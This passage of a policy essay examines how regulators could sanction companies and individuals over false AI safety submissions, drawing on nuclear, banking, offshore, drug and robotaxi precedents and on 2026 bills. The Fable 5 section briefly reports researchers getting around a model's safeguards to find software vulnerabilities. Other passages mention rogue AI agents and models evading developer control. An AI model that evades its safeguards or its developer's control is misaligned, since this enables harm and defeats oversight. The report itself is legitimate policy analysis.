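Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away the profit does not deter by itself, because a company that is only sometimes caught still profits on average. With a gain of $100 million and a 10% chance of detection, the state would need to add a fine of more than $900 million. Profits from inadequate testing would also be hard to separate from the rest of OpenAI's income.

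California and OpenAI are already in dispute over access to evidence. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted letters, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a state with subpoena power struggles to get records about an attack that the company disclosed, the chance of proving a defect that nobody has disclosed may be well below 10%. Other states have also turned to general law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter arguing that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

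The European Commission can obtain the records more directly because, since August 2026, it has been able to back its requests for information with fines under Article 101. A formal request must specify what the Commission wants, give a deadline and warn of the fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine, so a decision within four months would have been surprisingly fast. Its first case may well concern a bad answer rather than a dangerous model, since the Commission would only have to compare the answer with the developer's own files.

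## Sanctioning individuals

A fine on the company may not affect the jobs, bonuses or reputations of the people who filed a defective safety case. An individual sanction, such as a fine, ban or criminal penalty, falls on a named person. Imposing one usually requires more evidence, because the enforcer has to show what that person did and often what they knew.

At the hypothetical developer, an enforcer could investigate the evaluator who wrote the report, the internal reviewer, the project head, the safety lead in charge of the submission and the chief executive who approved the release. From test logs and messages, the enforcer will probably learn most about the evaluator and least about the chief executive, who had the most power to delay the release.

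### Signatures, fines, bans and criminal charges

A law can require a named officer to certify a submission. The best-known model is America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify that, to their knowledge, its financial reports contain no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated its internal controls. An enforcer then has to show that the certificate was false and that the signatory was at fault for signing it, but not that the signatory took part in a false report.

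How much certification achieves depends on its wording. A chief executive who certified that the 5% score was accurate "to my knowledge" would escape sanction if nobody had told them about the 240 refusals. A better certificate would state that the reviewers had the two weeks the framework promised and that the report described every unresolved objection. An investigator can check both statements, and nobody who knew how the review had gone could have signed that certificate honestly.

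Some rules impose personal fines on people who took part in a violation, such as an employee who changed a figure in the safety case from 31% to 13% and a manager who asked for the change. Other rules make a senior manager responsible for part of the business and fine that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. Under the second kind of rule, an enforcer could fine a safety lead who never asked how long the reviewers had, even if the safety lead did not know about the defect.

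A ban bars someone from a role or an industry. It can deter a person who could easily afford a fine, and it removes someone who has proved untrustworthy. But AI development has no licensed roles to ban anyone from. A regulator would have to define some, such as the person who signs a safety case or runs dangerous-capability tests, and a banned person might do the same work under another job title or in another country.

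A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and usually proof that the defendant knew of the wrongdoing, which makes chief executives hard to convict. All five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, an American hospital company, pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud. In 2005 a jury acquitted its former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, although he had certified the company's accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

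A few offences don't require knowledge. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. His fines came to $250. A prison sentence on the same basis would be much harder to defend, especially in a field where competent people miss things.

| Instrument | What the enforcer usually has to prove | Whom it reaches most easily |
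|---|---|---|
| Officer certification | The certificate was false, and the signatory knew or should have known | Whoever the law requires to sign, such as the safety lead or chief executive |
| Personal fine for taking part | The person helped to make the false submission | The author, or a manager who approved the text |
| Personal fine for poor oversight | The person did not take reasonable steps in their own area | The safety lead or another senior manager |
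| Ban | Deliberate misconduct, or unfitness for the role | Anyone whose career depends on that role |
| Criminal charge | Usually knowing deception, beyond reasonable doubt | The author and others whose messages show what they knew |

It is hard to decide when to sanction internal reviewers. A reviewer who approved the report without opening the results file was careless at best, but one who asked for more time and didn't get it has done little wrong. An enforcer should probably not sanction reviewers unless they had the power to refuse approval.

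### When a personal sanction adds to a company fine

If a fine on the company is large enough, its owners will want careful safety cases and will discipline staff who write careless ones. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell accepted this argument in 1993 but pointed out that an employer can usually do little worse than fire someone, whereas the state can impose heavier penalties, including prison. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman had already noted in 1984 that a company may not have enough money to pay the right fine.

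Suppose a start-up laboratory worth $200 million can gain $100 million by skipping a test, with a 10% chance of being caught. Deterring it would take a $1 billion fine, but it can lose no more than $200 million. Its expected loss is therefore only $20 million, so it skips the test. Fining its managers as well would add little, because they don't have the other $800 million. A ban or a prison sentence could still deter them, since neither depends on how much money they have.

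At a rich company, the problem can instead be that managers gain from a launch regardless of what the company later loses. In the earlier example, suppose the fine is $1.5 billion, enough to deter the owners, and the project head will earn a $3 million bonus for launching on schedule. If an enforcer later proves the defect, the company will take back the bonus and fire the project head, who will lose another $2 million in pay.

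| | Company | Project head |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching on schedule | $100 million | $3 million |
| Loss if the enforcer proves the defect | $1.5 billion | $5 million |
| Average loss at a 10% chance of proof | $150 million | $500,000 |
| Average result of skipping the test | Loses $50 million | Gains $2.5 million |

The project head skips the test, even though the company can expect to lose by skipping it. If the chance of proof is 10%, deterring the project head would require a potential personal loss of more than $30 million, which is $25 million more than they already stand to lose. Few employees could pay that. If signed records of each person's decisions raised the chance of proof to 50%, an additional penalty of just over $1 million would be enough. Better records would therefore be a more effective deterrent than a higher maximum fine.

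The board could also stop paying people to hit a launch date. This costs less than any sanction, and a large fine on the company gives the board a reason to do it. Personal sanctions add most when the board can't or won't act, for example because a founder controls it and owns much of the company.

In 1986, Kraakman developed a related idea about gatekeepers, people who can stop a violation by withholding their cooperation. Gatekeepers often gain little from the violation, so a smaller penalty can deter them. If approving a bad report is worth $50,000 to an internal reviewer in goodwill and future pay, a penalty of just over $500,000 would outweigh that gain if the chance of proving the violation is 10%. But this works only if the reviewer can stop the launch. A reviewer who gains nothing from approval and fears punishment for it will also reject sound cases, and each such rejection costs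 $600 million in the earlier example. It makes sense to punish reviewers for approvals they knew were wrong or gave without examining the case, but not for every approval that turns out badly.

### The Davis-Besse engineers

Prosecutors and a regulator both pursued individuals over misleading safety submissions about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked reactor operators about cracks in the nozzles that pass through a reactor vessel's lid. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), hoped to wait for a shutdown planned for 31 March 2002, and argued that its past inspections showed the plant could run safely until then.

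Senior NRC officials overrode a staff recommendation to shut the plant immediately and instead let it run until 16 February, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). Workers then discovered that leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC later said it would never have agreed to the delay if it had known the lid's condition.

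The Department of Justice alleged that FENOC staff had lied about inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000. They had told the NRC that engineers could inspect parts of the lid that were in fact impossible to inspect, and that engineers had completed corrosion procedures when they had not. Two of the staff had also supplied photographs with captions that falsely suggested good conditions for inspection.

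In January 2006 FENOC avoided a trial by making a deferred prosecution agreement. According to Corporate Crime Reporter, it agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community service projects, and a design engineer, Prasoon Goyal, also made a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors indicted David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, Andrew Siemaszko, a systems engineer, and Rodney Cook, a contractor. A jury convicted Geisen and acquitted Cook in October 2007, and another jury convicted Siemaszko in August 2008. Both convicted men got three years' probation and no prison time, with fines of $7,500 for Geisen and $4,500 for Siemaszko.

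The NRC also has a rule against deliberate misconduct, which forbids employees and contractors to submit information they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. An NRC panel concluded that Geisen had known since June 2001 that engineers could not inspect every nozzle, yet had failed to correct inaccurate slides at a meeting that October. The panel proposed a five-year ban from NRC-licensed work, partly because another former employee had already received one. The NRC (2006) made the ban effective immediately.

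Geisen asked for a hearing in February 2006, but the NRC commissioners postponed it to avoid conflicts with the criminal case. In August 2009, after Geisen had served more than three and a half years of the ban, a majority of the hearing board overturned it. NRC staff sought a review, and the commissioners sided with the board a year later.

Although the prosecution had succeeded under a higher standard of proof, the ban failed because the two cases used different tests of knowledge. The jury could convict Geisen even if he had only deliberately avoided learning the truth, whereas the NRC's rule required him to have actually known it. The verdict didn't show which the jury had found, so the board weighed the evidence itself and was not persuaded that he knew.

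An AI law with the same wording would let off a safety lead who suspected that the results file contained bad news and chose not to open it. Legislators should make the rule cover deliberate ignorance. They should also guarantee a prompt hearing to anyone under an immediate ban, because three years out of frontier AI could end a researcher's career even if the researcher later won the case.

### The TSB chief information officer

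In the case of the British bank TSB, the regulator did not have to show that anyone had lied. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its customer records to a new computer platform built by SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Banco Sabadell. The records transferred safely, but the platform failed immediately. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The bank took until December to return to normal and paid £32.7 million in compensation.

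TSB's regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time, £81,620. The amount would have been £116,600, but he settled early and got a 30% discount.

Since 2016, British banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve appointments to the most senior roles. These managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. Abarca was responsible for TSB's IT, including outsourced services. The PRA found that he had not done enough to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly, or to check that SABIS was ready to run the platform. SABIS relied on many subcontractors, and some of the assurances about them described work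 they expected to have ready rather than work they had finished.

An AI safety lead could make the same mistake by accepting a contractor's statement that it had tested a model thoroughly. In the example, asking how the contractor had scored refusals would have exposed the problem. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, the enforcer could penalise the safety lead for not asking, without having to prove that the lead knew the answer.

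The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to what counts as reasonable. Banks have moved computer systems many times, so a regulator can describe what competent supervision of a supplier involves. There is much less agreement about what competent elicitation involves in frontier AI. An AI regulator could start with simpler duties, such as giving reviewers enough time, reading the contractor's full report and answering written objections.

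The size of Abarca's fine is also a poor guide for penalties at AI developers. He paid about one six-hundredth of what the bank did, five years after the failure, and a similar amount would mean little to a senior manager at a frontier developer. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, gave up a bonus of about £2 million that he had reportedly been due for the migration, but the regulators announced no fine against him.

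### What AI law and the 2026 proposals do

No frontier-AI law in force appears to let a regulator fine a developer's officers for a false submission. California's penalty applies to the large developer and the European Union's applies to the provider, which in practice means the company. New York's law follows California's. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary of Illinois's law, mentions no penalties for executives.

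Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer, although it concerns harmful content rather than catastrophic risk. When the regulator, Ofcom, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company knowingly or recklessly gives false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it commits a crime and could face up to two years in prison. The act covers some AI services, such as chatbots that search the web, so a frontier developer's manager could already be liable for a false answer about one of them.

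In the United States, general laws fill part of the gap. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutors used this law against the Davis-Besse engineers. It would cover an evaluator who sent a federal agency an altered score, and a chief executive who knowingly approved it, but not a careless safety lead. It probably doesn't cover a report that goes only to a state. Securities law can reach executives who mislead investors about safety. In 2022 Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million to settle such a case over the 737 MAX, without admitting or denying the findings.

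The FRONTIER Act would require signatures from outside assessors and auditors but none from the developer's officers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the verifier's lead assessor certifies each assessment report and signs an opinion on whether the developer's planned corrections are adequate. The lead auditor signs each compliance audit. Nobody at the developer has to sign the transparency report or the post-assessment report, and the developer would pay any fines for false statements in them. The developer must name a contact person, but that person's only stated responsibility is to receive inquiries.

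This would be easy to change. The bill already expects developers to put senior staff in charge of implementing their frameworks, because the auditor must assess how the developer appoints and empowers them. Congress could require one of them to sign. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan is reworking the bill. The changes it lists would expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place, but none concerns executives.

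The bill provides for prison only when someone wilfully violates an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce suspending a model, or directs others to violate it. They could face up to ten years. Individuals who knew of the order and helped the developer break it could also face civil fines of up to $10 million a day. A chief executive who approved a false report about a model would not face prison under the bill, though prosecutors could turn to the general law on false statements.

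Other proposals from 2026 concern what developers build or what their systems do. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* appears to describe the same proposal, which supporters presented as an incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. A company could be liable under such a law even if its safety case had been honest.

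Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI systems that rival or surpass people across a broad range of tasks. Individuals who tried to violate or evade the restrictions could face up to 20 years in prison, according to a summary from the sponsors cited in Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose 20-year prison term for banned superintelligent AI development*. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty". NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) includes executives among those at risk and notes that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. The proposal would also create an agency to review powerful models. Lying to that agency to hide a banned system might count as evading the ban, but filing a false report about a permitted model would not.

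| Law or proposal | Conduct that could lead to criminal punishment | Does it cover a false safety submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal false-statements law, in force | Knowingly and wilfully lying in a federal matter (up to 5 years) | Yes, if the submission is a federal matter |
| FRONTIER Act | Wilfully violating an emergency order (up to 10 years) | No |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking incidents involving AI agents | Apparently not |
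| Sanders–Casar proposal | Violating or evading a ban on certain systems (up to 20 years) | Perhaps, if the lie hides a banned system |

Legislators who want an offence that does concern submissions could look at a proposal on road haulage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment Offered by Mr. Knott of North Carolina* (2026) would impose up to five years in prison on anyone who knowingly and wilfully uses a fraudulent certification to carry goods or passengers unlawfully. Its definition of fraud covers material omissions and documents that the person knows to be incomplete. An AI version could apply to someone who used a safety case they knew to be false to release a model. It would cover the developer that left out the 31%, whether or not the model hurt anyone.

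Some campaigners prefer to rely on ordinary criminal law after a disaster. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* argues that the threat of prosecution would make executives more careful, and that states could bring the cases if federal prosecutors would not. The threat may deter obvious recklessness, but prosecutors would have to connect the harm to a particular executive's decision, and an executive who expected no disaster would have little to fear.

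### Scapegoats, shared work, refusals and indemnities

Individual sanctions can fall on the wrong people. Prosecutors charged only one person over Boeing's deception, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. At Davis-Besse, prosecutors charged nobody more senior than Geisen. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* describes Siemaszko, one of the two men convicted, as the "whistleblower" in the case. If staff learn that the engineer closest to the problem takes the blame, they will write down fewer warnings.

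The best protection is to assign the legal duty, before anything goes wrong, to someone who can delay the launch. TSB's regulator could start with Abarca because his responsibilities were already documented. A junior author who objected in writing and didn't falsify anything should have a complete defence, even if they then finished the report as instructed. These measures don't remove the problem in criminal cases, where prosecutors must prove knowledge and will find the evidence most easily in the messages of the people who did the work.

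Many people also share responsibility for a safety case. In his answer to the NRC, Geisen said that several FENOC employees had compiled, presented and reviewed the submissions. He added that later submissions had corrected any errors, and that the NRC had all the underlying information when it made its decision. At an AI developer, one person might write the scoring script, another run the test and a third summarise it, without any of them seeing that the result was misleading.

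A duty to take reasonable steps deals with this better than a rule against lying, because it requires one person to find out whether the parts of the safety case fit together. The company can choose this person, provided it tells the regulator in advance. Senior managers will probably protect themselves by asking subordinates to sign their own certificates. A regulator should treat those certificates as evidence that the manager asked questions, but still hold the manager responsible.

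If individuals face penalties, safety staff may refuse to sign or may leave. Few people can run safety evaluations well, and they can easily find work that carries no personal risk. A developer might then fill the post with someone less careful or less informed. This is most likely if the law requires a promise that nobody can honestly make. No one could certify in good faith that a model has less than a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, but a competent safety lead could certify which tests the team ran, what they found and who disagreed. The chief executive should also sign, so that the risk of penalties doesn't fall only on the safety team.

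A signatory's refusal to sign can be useful to a regulator that learns of it. Listed companies in the United States must disclose within four business days that their auditor has resigned, along with any recent disagreements over the accounts. An AI law could require the same of developers when a signatory refuses to sign or leaves shortly before a filing. The developer could still appoint someone else, but the regulator would know to read that submission first.

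Companies can also remove the effect of a personal fine by paying it. FENOC had agreed to indemnify Geisen, and he produced the agreement when he claimed his legal costs from the NRC. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer's fines if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were acting in the company's interest. This condition should exclude knowing deception, but many cases settle without establishing what the officer believed. In the earlier example, the extra penalty of just over $1 million would have no effect on a project head whose employer had promised to cover it.

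Britain's Financial Conduct Authority bars firms from paying, or insuring against, the fines it imposes on their staff. An AI law could copy this while still letting developers pay for their staff's lawyers. Geisen's success against the NRC is a good reason to allow that, since few engineers could afford years of litigation against a regulator. A developer could raise salaries to compensate for the risk, but this would not cancel the deterrent, because the project head would receive the higher salary either way and would still have to pay the fine if caught. Bans are harder to compensate for, though a company could keep paying a banned executive.

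## Refusing or withdrawing permission

A company can pay a fine and keep its model in use, so a regulator may want to limit or stop the model when the safety case no longer supports the claim that it is safe. Doing so can also cost the developer far more than a fine. In the earlier example, a 50-day suspension at $20 million a day would cost $1 billion, about as much as the fine needed to deter the developer. The developer also has a reason to fix the problem quickly, because doing so can shorten the suspension.

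### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the base, where they persuade companies to comply. Warnings come next, then fines and criminal penalties, and the loss of a licence is at the top. A regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company resists and moves back down once the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator with a severe sanction at the top seldom has to use it, because companies know what will follow if persuasion fails.

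The sanctions that affect permission can form a pyramid of their own:

| Step | What a regulator might do in the invented example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Return the case for correction | Ask the developer to test a version trained not to refuse | The defect looks honest and the model is not yet in use |
| Impose conditions | Allow the model but not the tool for planning laboratory work | The danger comes from one feature or group of users |
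| Refuse acceptance | Block the release | The developer can't or won't fill the gap |
| Suspend the model | Take a released model off the market | There is evidence of serious danger, or the developer ignored a condition |
| Distrust all pending submissions | Stop reviewing the developer's other cases until outsiders have checked its data | Deception or repeated errors make its data unreliable |

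Danger and blame are separate reasons for a regulator to move up this pyramid. If the June update gave the model a dangerous ability that the developer honestly missed, the regulator should switch off the new tool at once, even though nobody deserves punishment. If someone changed 31% to 13% for an unreleased model, the public is in no immediate danger, but the regulator has good reason to doubt everything else the developer has filed.

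Relaxing scrutiny should also depend on evidence. A developer that reports its own error, reruns the test in front of an outside reviewer and gets a reassuring result has earned a return to ordinary review. A promise to do better is weaker evidence, especially if the developer has made one before.

The pyramid is an imperfect fit for AI. It works best when a regulator deals with a company many times and each side learns how the other behaves, but a frontier developer may release only a few major models a year. Starting with persuasion is also unwise when a single failure could kill thousands of people.

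Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that a regulator whose only strong sanction is drastic will rarely dare to use it. The FRONTIER Act partly has this problem because it provides little between a fine and an emergency order. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

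British regulations made in 1992 barred companies from operating an offshore installation unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. The regulations followed a fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, that killed 167 men in July 1988. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. The platform had a written permit system to prevent this, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that staff often did not follow it. His 1990 report recommended compulsory safety cases.

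Assessors usually send the operator written questions before considering refusal, and the operator answers them or revises the case. If serious gaps remain, the regulator can withhold acceptance, and the installation can't operate. After acceptance, the operator has to follow the procedures in the case, review it thoroughly at least every five years and obtain acceptance again for material changes. An inspector who finds a risk of serious injury can issue a prohibition notice, which stops the activity immediately and stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it.

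An AI regulator could copy much of this procedure. If material changes required fresh acceptance, the June update would have gone to the regulator before customers had the new tool. A five-year review would be far too slow, since developers replace their models within months. Judging the argument is harder. An offshore assessor can compare one platform with dozens of others and apply established engineering, while an AI assessor has no similar record of which inability arguments turned out to be right. An AI regulator with the same powers would therefore probably reject sound cases and accept defective ones more often than an offshore regulator does.

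Cullen also wanted to move offshore safety out of the Department of Energy, which was responsible for promoting oil production. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop models. The Commerce Department promotes American business, so this would recreate the conflict of interest that Britain removed.

### When the FDA stops trusting a company's data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat a whole set of submissions as unreliable under its Application Integrity Policy, which it adopted in 1991 after generic-drug companies bribed its reviewers and submitted false data.

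The process often starts with an inspection, when investigators compare an application with the original laboratory records. The FDA can invoke the policy if a company's wrongful acts raise significant questions about the reliability of its data. Wrongful acts include lies, bribes and patterns of errors caused by incompetence or negligence, so the agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. After invoking the policy, the FDA notifies the company and stops substantive scientific review of the affected applications until it has assessed whether their data are valid. The agency can make an exception when public health requires it.

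To get the FDA to resume review, the company has to cooperate with investigators, identify everyone involved in the wrongdoing and remove them from positions of authority over FDA matters. It must also use a qualified outside consultant to help search for other false or unreliable data, and commit in writing to a plan for correcting the causes. The FDA normally inspects the company again before resuming review.

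In February 2009 the agency invoked the policy against the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy over falsified data from its plant at Paonta Sahib. This stopped the review of applications that relied on the plant's data but did not by itself take Ranbaxy's existing drugs off the American market. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs and false statements, and the company agreed to pay a total of $500 million.

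The same reasoning applies well to frontier AI, because one team often tests several models with the same software. If a scoring script counted refusals as failures in one report, it probably did so in others. A regulator that found the 5% score should ask for every result the script has produced, whether or not anyone was at fault.

Two differences limit the comparison. A large drug company may have dozens of applications pending, while a frontier developer may have one important model awaiting release, so distrusting all its submissions could halt most of its business. The more important difference is that no new drug can go on sale without the FDA's approval, so the FDA can hurt a company just by not reviewing its applications. Under a disclosure regime, a developer whose reports went unread would only face less scrutiny. The regulator would need the power to bar new releases while it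 checked the data, or at least to make the developer pay an outside reviewer to repeat the tests.

### The Cruise robotaxi

The closest AI precedent for losing permission after misleading a regulator is Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under state permits. However, the harm in that case came from a car rather than a frontier model.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already used a lower step of the pyramid. In August 2023, shortly after a state commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid service, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes* describes growing public opposition to driverless cars in the city by that autumn.

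On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, moving another 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers later found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after side impacts.

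Cruise staff met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The California DMV (2023) states in its suspension order that Cruise failed to disclose the pullover, a manoeuvre that increased the risk of further injury. The Drive reported that the DMV learned about the pullover from another government agency and only then obtained the rest of the footage. Cruise maintained that it had shared the full video promptly. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings. Staff who knew about the dragging had relied on the video to show it instead of describing it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive them.

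On the fault scale, the conduct described in that account is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake, because anyone who knew that the car had dragged a woman 20 feet could have said so aloud, even over a poor connection.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, effective immediately and with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It did so because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order treats the omission of information as a danger in itself because it kept the department from evaluating the cars properly and in time. Cruise had five days to appeal but instead halted its driverless service across the country (*Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*). The company hoped to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch,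 *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. The financial penalties came later and were much smaller:

| Date | Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
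| September 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | A false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

The last of the three penalties was a criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding its robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year. The three penalties totalled about $2.1 million, less than GM expected to save in a day.

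The suspension was not the only reason Cruise, a $10 billion business, failed. GM closed it more than 13 months later, after Cruise had resumed driving in other states with safety drivers. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, had kept its permits and carried passengers in San Francisco throughout. Cruise was losing large sums even before the crash. It lost time, staff and public trust because of the suspension, when it most needed them, but a profitable company with a patient owner might have recovered.

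No one can say how much of the suspension was punishment for the omission. The DMV doubted the cars' safety as well as distrusting the company, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had told it everything. But an honest account on 3 October would have given Cruise a chance to propose a correction, such as disabling the pullover after a collision, before the regulator had reason to distrust it. Cruise later recalled its cars to change the pullover software.

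### Who could stop an AI model

No state or federal law requires a frontier developer to hold a permit like Cruise's. Existing and proposed powers let the government intervene against a model, but under most of them the government must show that the model is dangerous.

| Power | Who decides | Main ground | Is a defective safety case enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's robotaxi permits, in force | DMV | Unsafe cars or misrepresented safety information | Yes, if it misrepresents safety |
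| EU AI Act, Article 93, enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate action | Possibly |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Not by itself |
| Anthropic's draft, proposed | Federal judge | Imminent danger of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | No |

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding, which resembles the lower steps of the pyramid. Although these measures are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for not complying.

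The FRONTIER Act sets out its stop power in much more detail. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and justify the order with adequate evidence. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts.

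A court generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. In the invented example, the developer could therefore lose $900 million in 45 days before a judge assessed the evidence.

Violating an order would carry a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. For a single violation, the maximum fine is half of what the hypothetical developer would lose by obeying, so it might not secure compliance. The bill also lets the attorney general obtain an injunction and makes a wilful violation a crime. Those sanctions would probably matter more to a rich developer than the fine.

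Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays a Politico report, says that under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would need a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, even if the department's own officials had found an imminent risk. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An outside evaluator who identified such a danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson says the draft would give the government the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

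Senate negotiators considered something between the two. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let developers challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government would have, and their talks stalled later that month.

### The Fable 5 suspension

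The US government has already stopped a released frontier model without any of these powers. On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

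Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

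The government started at suspension on the pyramid and moved down to conditions 18 days later. It was not responding to a defective safety case. Anthropic had warned at launch that its safeguards were not perfect and that people would probably find ways around them. By Anthropic's account, the government suspended the model over a kind of weakness that the company had disclosed, though the company has an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

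This is a good argument for involving a judge. Another is that an official who can shut down a company's main product can use that power against a critic. In an earlier dispute, a federal court in March 2026 temporarily blocked the administration's ban on government use of Anthropic's technology and its designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* quotes Judge Rita Lin's view that the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", which had publicly criticised the Pentagon's terms.

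The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the June order, since the government could have given a different reason, such as preventing foreign access to sensitive technology.

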